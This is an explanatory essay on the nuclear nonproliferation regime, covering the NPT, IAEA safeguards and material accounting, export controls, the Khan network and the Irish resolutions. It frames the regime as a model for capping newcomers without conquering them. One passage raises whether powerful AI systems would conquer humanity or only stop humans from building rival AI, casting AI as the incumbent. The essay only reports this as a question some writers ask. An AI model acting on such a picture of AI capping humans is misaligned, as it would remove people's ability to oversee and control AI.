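# The Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime as a Precedent for Capping Newcomers Without Conquering Them

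## What the regime is and why it is cited as a precedent

The nuclear nonproliferation regime is the set of agreements, inspections, export rules and national policies that keep most countries from building nuclear weapons. Its core is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. The treaty recognizes the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a United Nations-affiliated body in Vienna, runs safeguards, the accounting and inspections used to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Countries that sell nuclear technology have agreed on supplier controls, which are common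 rules on what they will export and on what conditions. Individual governments also use alliances, diplomatic pressure, sanctions and, in a few cases, air strikes to prevent proliferation.

The regime bears on whether strong states can stop others from gaining a dangerous capability and still leave them sovereign, a question that extends beyond nuclear policy. Victors have often disarmed defeated countries by occupying them, as the Allies did with Germany and Japan in 1945. Most of the NPT's non-nuclear members joined without being defeated or occupied. They kept their governments, laws and armies and agreed to forgo only nuclear weapons.

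An incumbent is an actor that already has the capability in question and wants few others to get it. A newcomer is an actor that could acquire the capability but that incumbents are holding back. Newcomers can be old states such as Japan and Sweden or states founded in the 1960s. A cap limits one capability and leaves the newcomer self-governing in other matters. Conquest means taking over the newcomer's territory or government.

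Inspections, sanctions and bombing raids are not conquest on this definition, because the country's own government still rules afterwards. The distinction is useful, but it can make the incumbents look more restrained than they are. The United States and Israel launched strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026, and by October Tehran was demanding changes to an American naval blockade, as the Indian outlet Zee News reported in *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke*. Nobody has conquered Iran, yet it would be odd to say the incumbents have left Iranians alone. The nuclear record shows that incumbents can refrain from conquering newcomers without leaving them in peace.

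### Fissile material and the overlap with civil power

A cap on nuclear weapons is feasible because every weapon needs fissile material, which is scarce. The atoms of fissile material split when neutrons strike them and release more neutrons, which sustains the reaction. In practice, the material is either plutonium or uranium rich in the isotope uranium-235. Uranium-235 makes up less than one per cent of the uranium in the ground, and plutonium is almost absent from nature and forms inside reactors as their fuel burns. A government can train physicists and buy ordinary explosives without attracting much notice, but it cannot build a bomb without fissile material.

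There are two ways to produce that material, enrichment and reprocessing, and civil industry uses both. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors need only slightly enriched fuel. Iran's Bushehr power station, for example, uses Russian uranium enriched to 4.5%, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material since June* (2026). Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90%. Iran is believed to hold some 972 pounds (about 440 kilograms) of uranium enriched to up to 60%, which is far above what a power station normally requires and a short technical step below weapons grade. Reprocessing separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, and that plutonium can be used in reactors or weapons.

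According to Adam Scheinman, a former American nonproliferation envoy, this overlap is why governments have tried since the start of the nuclear age to limit the spread of both technologies. Scheinman (2021), in *Crossing the Nonproliferation-Disarmament Divide*, counts it as a major success that so few states have them, though he says nobody fully understands why. He lists high cost, export controls, national preference and the unwelcome attention a plant attracts as possible reasons. His comparison of Japan with Iran shows that political barriers matter as well as technical ones. Japan has both an enrichment plant and a plutonium separation plant, so the technical barriers to a Japanese bomb are low, but Japan is an American ally in good standing under the treaty and the political barriers are high. Iran built enrichment plants in secret, and Scheinman rates both kinds of barrier low there.

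Japan's position is called latency, meaning it has the technology to build a weapon fairly soon but has not built one. In his review *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint* (2010), the nonproliferation scholar William Potter observes that most countries with peaceful nuclear programmes seriously considered military ones at some point, and that the overwhelming majority of those that began military work dropped it well before they had a weapon.

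Anyone designing a cap therefore had to choose between forbidding the fuel technology outright, which would deny newcomers a source of electricity that incumbents enjoyed, and permitting it under inspection, which would leave newcomers part of the way to a bomb. In its early history, the regime largely moved from something close to the first policy to the second.

### From the Baruch Plan to the treaty

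The first proposal went much further than anything in force today. In early 1946 a group under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, a public administrator, recommended that an international Atomic Development Authority own all the world's fissile material. The group did not think it would be enough to inspect national plants, as the IAEA does now.

President Truman gave the negotiation to Bernard Baruch, an adviser to several presidents. Baruch kept most of the scheme but added penalties for violators, which he said would be "immediate and certain" (OSTI, the US Energy Department's technical information office) and which no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would also eliminate its own stockpile, but only once the Authority could ensure that no other state was able to build a bomb (Carnegie Endowment, 2005).

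Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a counterproposal, and in October the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, denounced the American plan as a device for keeping an atomic monopoly. At the end of the year ten members voted for the report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then kept the plan from going further. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on papers from Stalin's files, the Soviet leadership tried hard to look reasonable in these talks, but Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up, and that Stalin understood that Truman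 would not give up his weapons either.

The order of concessions mattered because the Soviet Union would have had to renounce the bomb while the United States still held some, and trust that the Americans would give theirs up later. The Soviet Union was strong enough to refuse, and it tested its own weapon in 1949, so the earliest attempt at a cap failed against the newcomer the Americans most wanted to stop.

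President Eisenhower tried a different approach in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations General Assembly on 8 December 1953. He proposed an international agency that would help countries use nuclear technology for civil ends. Eighty-one nations unanimously approved the Statute of the resulting agency, the IAEA, on 23 October 1956, and it came into force on 29 July 1957 (IAEA 2016). IAEA's *History* still describes the agency's two jobs as promoting and controlling the atom. Under the Statute, the agency is to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its assistance serves no military purpose. Baruch's Authority would have owned the material, whereas the IAEA leaves it in national hands and checks what governments do with it.

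The agency's Statute did not oblige any country to forgo nuclear weapons. Pressure for such an obligation grew in the 1960s. In 1961 the General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution calling for an agreement that would bar states without the bomb from getting it and states with the bomb from helping them. Scheinman traces the American turn towards a worldwide treaty to Washington's alarm at China's first nuclear test, in 1964. Until then the Johnson administration had been discussing the transfer of nuclear weapons to Europe for NATO's defence. Moscow had much to gain from a rule that kept Germany and Japan from getting the bomb.

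The United States and the Soviet Union settled the core of the treaty, its first two articles, almost alone, according to PIR Center's *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT* (2025), a history from a Russian research institute. American negotiators also had to bargain with their own allies. On 24 August 1967 the two superpowers separately submitted identical drafts to the Eighteen Nation Committee on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva. Revised drafts followed on 18 January and 11 March 1968, according to United Nations records. The General Assembly endorsed the result on 12 June by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)*, and the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed on 1 July. The treaty took effect in 1970, after those three and forty other signatories had ratified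 it.

Newcomers changed the treaty's text. Scheinman points out that the American and Soviet drafts contained no duty to disarm. States without nuclear weapons insisted on one to balance their own pledge not to acquire them.

### Who owes what to whom

Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published on the website of the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. A country that tests its first bomb today therefore cannot become a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, even though it has nuclear weapons.

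In Article I, the incumbents promise not to give nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help, encourage or induce a state without such weapons to make or acquire them. In Article II, the non-nuclear members promise not to receive nuclear weapons, make them, or seek help in making them.

Under Article III, non-nuclear members must also accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities, whether on their territory or under their control elsewhere. The treaty does not require the nuclear-weapon states to accept such safeguards. All parties, including the nuclear-weapon states, agree to supply nuclear material and specialised equipment to non-nuclear states only where safeguards will apply, which is the legal basis for supplier controls. The article limits safeguards to the "exclusive purpose" of verifying the treaty's obligations and requires that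 they avoid hampering the parties' economic or technological development.

Article IV, the civil half of the treaty's bargain, recognises every party's "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes without discrimination, so long as the party respects Articles I and II. Parties also undertake to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information, and those able to do so are to help others, with particular regard for developing regions. The treaty does not cap enrichment or ban reprocessing. Non-nuclear states renounce nuclear explosives, but dual-use plants remain lawful under safeguards. Potter counts the conflict between this right and its prudent exercise among the treaty's built-in weaknesses.

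Article VI, a single sentence, commits each party to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date", on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general and complete disarmament. The duty applies to all members, though only some have nuclear arsenals to give up. According to Scheinman, most non-nuclear parties hold that the nuclear-weapon states must achieve disarmament, while others read the article as an aspiration. The drafting gives the second reading some support, because the disarmament clause has no deadline and no procedure for checking compliance. By contrast, a founding member had to open safeguards talks within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force and bring an agreement into force within eighteen months of starting them.

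Unlike Baruch's plan, the treaty also contains no schedule of penalties. Enforcement depends on what the IAEA, the Security Council and individual governments choose to do. The treaty is nearly impossible to amend, because Article VIII requires the votes of a majority of the parties, including all the nuclear-weapon states and every party then on the IAEA's board.

Leaving is much easier. Under Article X a party may withdraw if it decides for itself that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice and explain what those events are. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* includes a declassified warning from a State Department analyst, written before the treaty opened for signature, that a member could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy", then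 withdraw and quickly acquire a weapon. The proposed remedy, outside the treaty, was a continuing American presence around the world, so that vulnerable countries would feel less need of a bomb. Article X also provided for a conference after twenty-five years to decide how long the treaty should last, and on 11 May 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely.

### Members, holdouts and one departure

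The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations press release *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). That conference, like the two before it, ended without an agreed document. China and France did not join the treaty until 1992, according to a Bowdoin College course page, so for its first two decades two of the five states it recognised as nuclear powers were not bound by it.

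India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the Nuclear Museum. South Sudan became independent only in 2011 and has no nuclear weapons programme. The other three have nuclear weapons, though Israel does not officially acknowledge having them. Because they never joined the treaty, they did not violate it by building these weapons.

North Korea is the only state to have left the treaty. It joined as a non-nuclear member, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and has since tested nuclear weapons. Its legal status is still disputed, which probably explains why Bowdoin's page, which excludes North Korea, counts 190 parties and the United Nations counts 191. North Korea, the five recognised powers and the three armed states that never joined are the nine states with nuclear weapons.

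Some states have also given up nuclear weapons. South Africa built them in secret, dismantled them and joined the treaty as a non-nuclear member in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which had Soviet warheads on their soil when the USSR collapsed, gave them up and joined on the same terms.

Iran, a member since 1970, may become the next to leave. Its parliament had withdrawal on the agenda in October 2026 and was still debating it in mid-November. By then, the American midterm elections seemed to have made a new full-scale attack less likely for the moment, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

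Some writers on artificial intelligence are interested in this arrangement. They ask whether AI systems far more powerful than people would need to conquer humanity to be safe from competitors, or whether they would only stop humans from building rival AI and otherwise leave them alone. In the second case, the AI systems are the incumbents and humans are the newcomers under the cap.

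## How the cap is enforced inside a sovereign country

The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges its non-nuclear members to accept safeguards, but it leaves the procedure to a separate agreement between each government and the IAEA. Nearly all of these agreements follow the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153. They are called comprehensive because they cover all nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, including material the government has failed to declare. The IAEA has no police force and cannot force its way into a site. It relies on each government to keep accounts of its own uranium and plutonium, and its inspectors check those accounts against the material.

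### Declaring and accounting for the material

Full accounting begins only when uranium is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich, so it does not cover uranium in the mine or the ore mill. If a government asks, the agency must also exempt up to a total of one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium (enriched uranium counts for less than its full weight) and ten tonnes of natural uranium.

Within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect, the government sends the IAEA an initial report listing all the material the agreement covers. It also supplies design information for every nuclear plant, covering its purpose, capacity and layout, the path material takes through it and how the operator measures that material. If a government considers some drawings too sensitive to send to Vienna, inspectors can study them on its premises. Governments usually had to supply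 design information for a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material went in. In 1992 the IAEA's 35-country Board of Governors changed this so that governments report a new plant as soon as they decide to build it.

The agency uses the design information to divide each plant into material balance areas, zones where operators can measure everything that enters and leaves. The operator records each movement, and the government reports the month's changes within 30 days of the month's end. From time to time the operator also stops to take stock of what is physically there. The difference between the books and the stocktaking is the "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

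MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

Suppose an area starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships out 60 kg. The books show 90 kg. If the stocktaking finds 89.5 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 0.5 kg.

The meaning of that half kilogram depends on the kind of plant. A power reactor handles fuel in sealed assemblies that an inspector can count, so its MUF should be zero, and any other figure suggests a mistake or a theft. A reprocessing plant dissolves fuel in acid and moves plutonium through tanks and pipes as a liquid and then a powder. Every weighing and chemical analysis has some error, and some material sticks to the equipment, so even an honest operator will report a MUF that is not zero. Sometimes it will be negative, meaning the plant measured more plutonium than its records show.

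### Seals, cameras and inspectors

The accounts would be of little use if the operator could falsify them. In its glossary of safeguards terms, the IAEA (2022) lists ways a government might try, such as overstating shipments and waste, replacing stolen fuel assemblies with dummies, or borrowing fuel from another plant during inspections. The agency therefore puts tamper-indicating seals on containers and equipment and installs cameras, where the detailed arrangements for the plant allow them. If the seal on a store of spent fuel is intact, an inspector doesn't have to measure everything inside again. Seals and cameras can't stop anyone from taking the material, but they make it hard to do so without leaving a trace.

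Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA can make three kinds of inspection. Ad hoc inspections check the initial report, later changes to it, and material crossing the border. In routine inspections, inspectors compare the plant's records with the government's reports and with the material itself, and may take their own measurements and obtain duplicate samples. The agency can call for a special inspection when it considers the government's information inadequate.

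The model agreement limits these visits tightly. Routine inspectors may see the records and visit only the "strategic points" that the agency and the government have agreed on in advance. They must normally give 24 hours' notice at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice elsewhere, although the agency may make some routine visits unannounced. The agreement also caps the amount of routine inspection. For a reactor, the annual limit is 50 days of one inspector's work. The government may reject individual inspectors and send its own officials to accompany the rest. Inspectors may not operate any equipment or give orders to the staff.

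A special inspection can go beyond the strategic points, but the agency must first consult the government and obtain its agreement. If the government refuses, the Board can declare access "essential and urgent" and call on the government to comply at once, but it cannot force compliance. When North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, the agency could only report the refusal.

### From a discrepancy to the Security Council

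Most discrepancies end with a corrected entry or a new measurement. When one does not, the agency's Director General takes it to the Board. Under paragraph 19 of the model agreement, the Board can act if it finds that the agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion", even without proof that a government has diverted material to a bomb. The government therefore bears much of the burden of giving inspectors enough access and evidence to rule diversion out, but the Board must give it every reasonable opportunity to offer reassurance. The Board may also ask for a fuller investigation. Its request about suspected undeclared material in Iran led to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

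After an adverse finding, the Board can use its powers under Article XII of the IAEA's Statute to call on the government to put matters right. It can also cut off the agency's technical help, suspend the country's privileges of membership and report the case to all members, the General Assembly and the Security Council. The government cannot take the finding to arbitration, though it can do so with many other disputes about the agreement.

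The Security Council can impose binding sanctions or authorise force. Each of its five permanent members, which are the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states, can veto either measure. A newcomer with an ally among the five can therefore break its agreement without facing either. Governments that lose patience with this procedure may impose their own sanctions or, as in Iraq and Iran, launch air strikes.

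The IAEA cannot confiscate plutonium, shut down a plant or punish an official. Its agreements also leave some military activity uninspected. A government may withdraw material from safeguards for a non-explosive military use, such as fuel for a submarine reactor. It must promise not to make a weapon with that material and keep the agency informed of its quantity and composition, but the agency receives no classified information about the project. Engineers who work on the conventional explosives in a bomb design, with no uranium or plutonium present, generally have nothing to declare under the agreement. The agreement lasts only as long as the country remains in the treaty, so a government can lawfully end inspections by withdrawing.

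Even a government that stays in the treaty controls inspectors' access in practice. In November 2025, five months after air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, the IAEA (2025) told its Board that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged plants but that it still needed more cooperation from Iran.

### How much material, and how fast

The stated objective of a comprehensive agreement is the "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material. The IAEA has put numbers on both terms. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material from which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. It allows for material lost during conversion and machining, so it is larger than the amount needed in the finished weapon. The figure is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of contained uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is at least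 20% uranium-235. Iran's stock of about 440 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60% contains up to 264 kg of uranium-235, or about ten significant quantities.

How quickly inspectors need to detect a diversion of nuclear material depends on how long a government would need to turn it into metal weapon parts. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) estimates this conversion time on the cautious assumption that the government has already built the necessary workshops, tested the process and made the rest of the bomb. The 2001 edition of the IAEA Safeguards Glossary sets goals for how soon a diversion should be detected, which determine how often inspectors visit. These goals apply to countries where the agency has not yet concluded that there is no hidden nuclear activity. Elsewhere it may allow more time.

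| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal; 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium, not yet used in a reactor | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal; 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg, as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
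| Uranium enriched below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The goals for how quickly inspectors should detect a diversion match the time needed to turn material into weapon parts well for used fuel and low-enriched uranium, but badly for the most dangerous materials. A government that took plutonium metal the day after an inspection could have finished parts in ten days, when the next monthly visit might still be almost three weeks away. This weakness matters a good deal wherever a newcomer has its own enrichment or reprocessing plant, as Japan does, but little in the many countries that hold no separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium. It is much of the reason the incumbents worry about those plants.

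### Ten bombs' worth of measurement error

Accounting can fall far short at a large reprocessing plant. Japan designed its plant at Rokkasho to separate roughly 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. The IAEA gives 1% as the expected uncertainty in closing a plutonium balance at a reprocessing plant, a value that dates from operating experience in the 1970s. One per cent of 8 tonnes is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

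This 80 kg is the standard deviation of the errors, a measure of their typical spread, so inspectors could reliably detect only a larger loss. The agency usually accepts a false-alarm rate of no more than about 5% and, when it wants a high chance of detection, aims for 90%. If the errors follow a bell curve, a 5% false-alarm rate means raising the alarm only when the MUF exceeds about 1.64 standard deviations, or 132 kg. A real loss would have to reach about 2.93 standard deviations, or 234 kg, for the MUF to exceed that threshold nine times out of ten. That is about 29 significant quantities of plutonium. If the operator diverted one significant quantity of 8 kg over the year, the probability of an alarm would be about 6%, compared with 5% if nothing had been taken.

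Closing the balance more often helps. Each month the plant would handle about 667 kg, 1% of which is 6.7 kg, so a sudden theft of 8 kg within one month would raise the alarm about one time in three. (This simple calculation leaves out the error in estimating the plutonium still in the tanks and pipes, which makes detection harder.) Near-real-time accountancy goes further, with the operator keeping detailed records for each item and piece of equipment and making them available to the agency almost at once. This approach works less well against slow theft. If the instruments always err in the same direction, the monthly errors again add up to 80 kg over the year, and someone who removes two-thirds of a kilogram a month could go unnoticed.

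The agency fills the rest of the gap by monitoring the plant. During construction, inspectors check that the pipes run where the drawings show them, because plutonium could leave through a hidden outlet without being measured. Cameras, seals and radiation detectors cover the exits through which plutonium could leave, and inspectors test the operator's instruments and send samples for independent analysis. At a large reprocessing plant, the agency can also keep inspectors on site more or less continuously. The ceiling in INFCIRC/153 permits this because it grows with the square root of the amount of plutonium, reaching about 2,700 inspector-days a year for 8,000 kg.

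These measures can make it difficult to steal material unseen, but they do not make the accounts more exact. Confidence that nobody has taken 8 kg from such a plant rests mostly on the cameras and the verified design, and the agency cannot give a probability for it comparable to the one it calculates for the accounts. It is therefore important to the cap that few countries have reprocessing plants, as Scheinman observed. Safeguards are much easier to apply to a country that has only power reactors and buys its fuel abroad.

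### Iraq and the search for undeclared plants

The safeguards described so far apply to plants that the government has declared to the IAEA. Iraq joined the treaty in 1969, and for years inspectors visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared reactor fuel in order. The rules on strategic points limited them to a handful of buildings on a much larger site. Iraqi scientists were working on a bomb in other buildings at Tuwaitha and at secret sites elsewhere.

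The inspectors learned the extent of this only after the Gulf War of 1991. As a condition of the ceasefire, the Security Council required Iraq to submit to much more intrusive inspections than those under its safeguards agreement, and it told the IAEA to find and destroy the nuclear programme. In June 1991 inspectors photographed lorries carrying heavy equipment away from a military site near Fallujah while Iraqi guards fired shots into the air. The lorries were carrying parts of calutrons, large magnetic machines that separate uranium isotopes. The United States had used calutrons to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned them as wasteful, so Western specialists had not expected anyone to build them again. Iraq also had a centrifuge project, with help from European engineers and companies. The programme had employed thousands of people, though it had made far less than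 one significant quantity of enriched uranium.

Another plan came to light in 1995. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, the Iraqi government had started a crash effort to extract highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded reactor fuel, hoping to have enough for a weapon before the agency noticed. Inspectors found all the fuel in place in November 1990, and the war stopped the work before Iraq had diverted any. The accounts were correct throughout, so correct accounts are weak evidence of a government's intentions. The thorough inspections of 1991 took place in a country that had just lost a war, and no undefeated government has accepted the powers that the Security Council gave the inspectors in Iraq.

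The IAEA responded in 1993 with a reform plan called Programme 93+2, which aimed to check whether a country's declaration was complete as well as correct. Some of its measures needed no new law. For instance, inspectors began wiping surfaces in nuclear plants with cotton cloths and sending the cloths to laboratories. Enrichment leaves microscopic particles of uranium on walls and equipment, and the proportions of isotopes in a single particle can reveal that a plant declared as making fuel enriched to 4% has been making uranium much closer to weapons grade.

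Other measures required governments to agree to new obligations. The Board approved a model for these, the Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540), on 15 May 1997. A country that brings the protocol into force must report on its uranium mines and ore plants, on uranium not yet pure enough for ordinary accounting, and on waste that contains plutonium or highly enriched uranium and is no longer under safeguards. It must also declare fuel-cycle research that involves no nuclear material, the manufacture of items such as centrifuge parts, and exports of specified nuclear equipment. Under these rules, Iraq would have had to declare its calutron and centrifuge workshops, and hiding them would itself have been a breach.

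The protocol also gives inspectors "complementary access" to places outside the agreed strategic points, usually at 24 hours' notice. On a nuclear site they can ask to enter any building, with as little as two hours' notice if they are already there for another inspection. If the agency has a question about a location that the government never declared, it can ask to take environmental samples there. Inspectors still cannot search the country at will. The government can shield commercial or military secrets from view, and if it refuses entry, the agency must again go to the Board.

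The IAEA compares its findings with satellite images, trade records, scientific publications and information from governments, including their intelligence services. If it sees no sign of diversion or hidden activity, it draws the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful use. It can then reduce routine inspections at some plants, which gives governments a reason to accept the protocol.

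### Which countries the inspectors reach

In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 nuclear plants and other locations. Its regular budget for safeguards was only about €160 million a year in the mid-2020s, excluding voluntary contributions. The 190 states include the five nuclear-weapon states, which voluntarily offer some of their civil plants for inspection, and India, Israel and Pakistan, whose agreements cover particular plants or materials.

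By 30 June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements in force had also brought an Additional Protocol into force, according to the IAEA. The treaty requires a comprehensive safeguards agreement, but most governments regard the protocol as voluntary, so a country can stay in good standing while denying inspectors the powers that the Iraqi case showed they needed. Equatorial Guinea, Guinea and Somalia, all members of the treaty, had no comprehensive agreement in force at the end of 2024, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*.

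Even with a protocol in force, the agency may be unable to rule out hidden activity. For 2024, it drew the broader conclusion for 75 of the 137 states that had both kinds of agreement, according to Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025), a reprint of the agency's own release. For another 61, it could vouch only for the material that governments had declared, because it was still evaluating whether the declarations were complete.

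The agency also applies lighter rules to countries with little or no nuclear material. In mid-2025, 99 states had a "small quantities protocol", which suspends much of the ordinary procedure. Under the original version, from 1974, a government need not send an initial report or admit inspectors. The Board recognised in 2005 that this was a weakness and tightened the text, but 13 states still had the old version in force. Most of them probably pose no danger, but the agency has few means of its own to confirm this.

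### Controls on what suppliers sell

Inspectors look for a weapons programme after it has begun, while export controls are meant to deprive it of equipment. The treaty allows exports of such equipment to non-nuclear states only under safeguards, but it does not list the items covered. In 1971 a group of supplier states began meeting under a Swiss official, Claude Zangger, to draw up a list. The Zangger Committee calls it a "trigger list" because exporting anything on it triggers the requirement for safeguards.

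India showed in 1974 that this was not enough by testing a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Because neither India nor France had joined the treaty, several of the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which did not depend on treaty membership. The group published its first guidelines in 1978 and now has 48 member governments.

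The guidelines have two parts, each with its own list. Part 1 covers reactors, reprocessing and enrichment plants, the equipment made especially for them and the related technology. Suppliers attach conditions to these exports, including safeguards, physical protection and limits on resale, and they exercise particular restraint over enrichment and reprocessing. Many newcomers regard that restraint as a denial of technology the treaty promised them. Suppliers added Part 2 in 1992, after inspectors discovered how much ordinary industrial equipment Iraq had bought for its bomb. It covers dual-use goods, such as high-strength steel and precision machine tools, which have legitimate industrial uses but could also make a major contribution to a weapon.

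Both sets of guidelines are political commitments. Neither group has inspectors or a court, and the IAEA belongs to neither. Each government writes the lists into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions, so the controls work only as well as each exporting country's customs officers and prosecutors enforce them. They do not bind countries outside the groups.

### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, exploited these limits. In the early 1970s he worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German company that enriches uranium in centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to separate its isotopes. He returned to Pakistan in the mid-1970s with knowledge of the designs and of the companies that supplied the parts, and later ran the enrichment plant at Kahuta that made Pakistan's weapons uranium. Khan's buyers ordered valves,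 metal tubes and other components separately from European companies, many of which could sell them legally because the early control lists concentrated on complete centrifuge assemblies.

From the late 1980s, Khan and his associates used their purchasing network to sell centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya placed the largest order, for a complete enrichment plant, and also received documents describing a nuclear warhead. To fill the order, the associates had components made in countries with weak export controls. A factory in Malaysia made centrifuge parts from drawings that did not reveal their purpose to most of the staff, and trading companies in Dubai forwarded shipments under false descriptions. Workshops in Turkey, South Africa and other countries supplied equipment. German and British licensing officers could not block parts that never passed through their countries.

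American and British intelligence services, not the IAEA, uncovered A. Q. Khan's nuclear trade by penetrating his network. In October 2003 they had a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to Italy, where officials removed crates of Malaysian-made centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004.

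Two months later the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges every state, including those outside the suppliers' groups, to control sensitive exports and outlaw private trade in nuclear weapons technology. The resolution closed the legal gap, though many governments were slow to write and enforce the laws it required. Khan never stood trial for these sales. Pakistan's president pardoned him the day after his confession, and the government never allowed the IAEA to question him in person.

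## The view that newcomers accepted a bargain worth having

Many newcomers had their own reason to want inspections and export controls, which can look like burdens that the incumbents put on everyone else. A government gains little from its own promise to forgo nuclear weapons, but a good deal if a neighbouring country makes the same promise and has to admit inspectors. On this view, the treaty benefits a non-nuclear state chiefly by binding its neighbours, and the five recognised nuclear powers matter less than their place in the text suggests.

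### The Irish resolutions

Ireland, a small neutral country, put forward the idea a decade before the treaty. In *Address by Mr. Frank Aiken to the United Nations General Assembly*, Frank Aiken (1958), its minister for external affairs, proposed that no state outside the existing "nuclear club" should make, buy or possess nuclear weapons. He wanted these states to accept the limit as permanent and let the United Nations supervise their civil nuclear work. He admitted that he was asking more of the larger non-nuclear countries than of the small ones.

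A month later, Aiken (1958) gave his reasons in *Press Release containing a Speech by Minister of External Affairs Frank Aiken*. He argued that the great powers had reached a stalemate because each could retaliate. Regional enemies had no such protection, and the first of them to get the bomb would hold "a temporary but enormous advantage" that it would be tempted to exploit. One old-fashioned bomb in a local quarrel could pull the great powers into a general war. Aiken also answered the charge that his plan created two classes of state. He said a country that chooses not to make a weapon gives up no more sovereignty than by signing any other convention.

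Washington disliked the plan at first. In 1958 the State Department called it "potentially dangerous" and listed six reasons to oppose it, according to *How Ireland helped avoid nuclear war*. The Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor* identifies the main obstacle as NATO's interest in sharing control of nuclear weapons among its members. In 1958 Aiken won a vote on a single paragraph, by 37 to none with 44 abstentions, and withdrew the rest, as he told the Irish parliament in the Oireachtas' *Nuclear Disarmament* (1959). In 1960 the UN General Assembly passed *Prevention of the wider dissemination of nuclear weapons* by 68 votes to none, with 26 abstentions.

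The Irish delegate Seán Ronan (1961), in *Irish Resolution on Preventing the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, described the final round to his ministry. France would have abstained, so the Irish arranged for the committee to adopt the text by acclamation. Aiken told the delegates that non-nuclear countries felt pressure to acquire the bomb out of fear that their opponents would. Iraq voiced such a fear in the debate when it accused Israel of building a reactor, with French help, that could serve a weapons programme. Israel's delegate replied that his country's research was peaceful and that his government took other governments at their word unless it had proof otherwise. Iraq had no means of checking, and Israel later built nuclear weapons, which Iraq also tried to do.

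An early Irish draft would have committed states to the inspection needed to show that each was keeping its commitments. In deference to Moscow, the Irish moved inspection out of the operative part. In the text that the UN General Assembly (1961) adopted, it appears as a phrase in the preamble, "subject to inspection and control". The newcomers therefore got a promise to seek a treaty, but very little about the inspection that would let them trust one another.

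### Two neighbours and a bomb

A small model shows why inspection matters so much to this argument. Suppose two hostile neighbours, A and B, can each build a bomb or abstain. Each most prefers that neither has one, since bombs are expensive and dangerous to own. Its second choice is to be the only one armed, its third is for both to be armed, and its last is to be unarmed beside an armed enemy. The scores below are invented, and A's is listed first.

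| | B abstains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A abstains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A arms** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both neighbours abstain, neither gains by arming, because its payoff would drop from 4 to 3. If both have armed, neither will disarm alone, because its payoff would drop from 2 to 0. Both outcomes are stable, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

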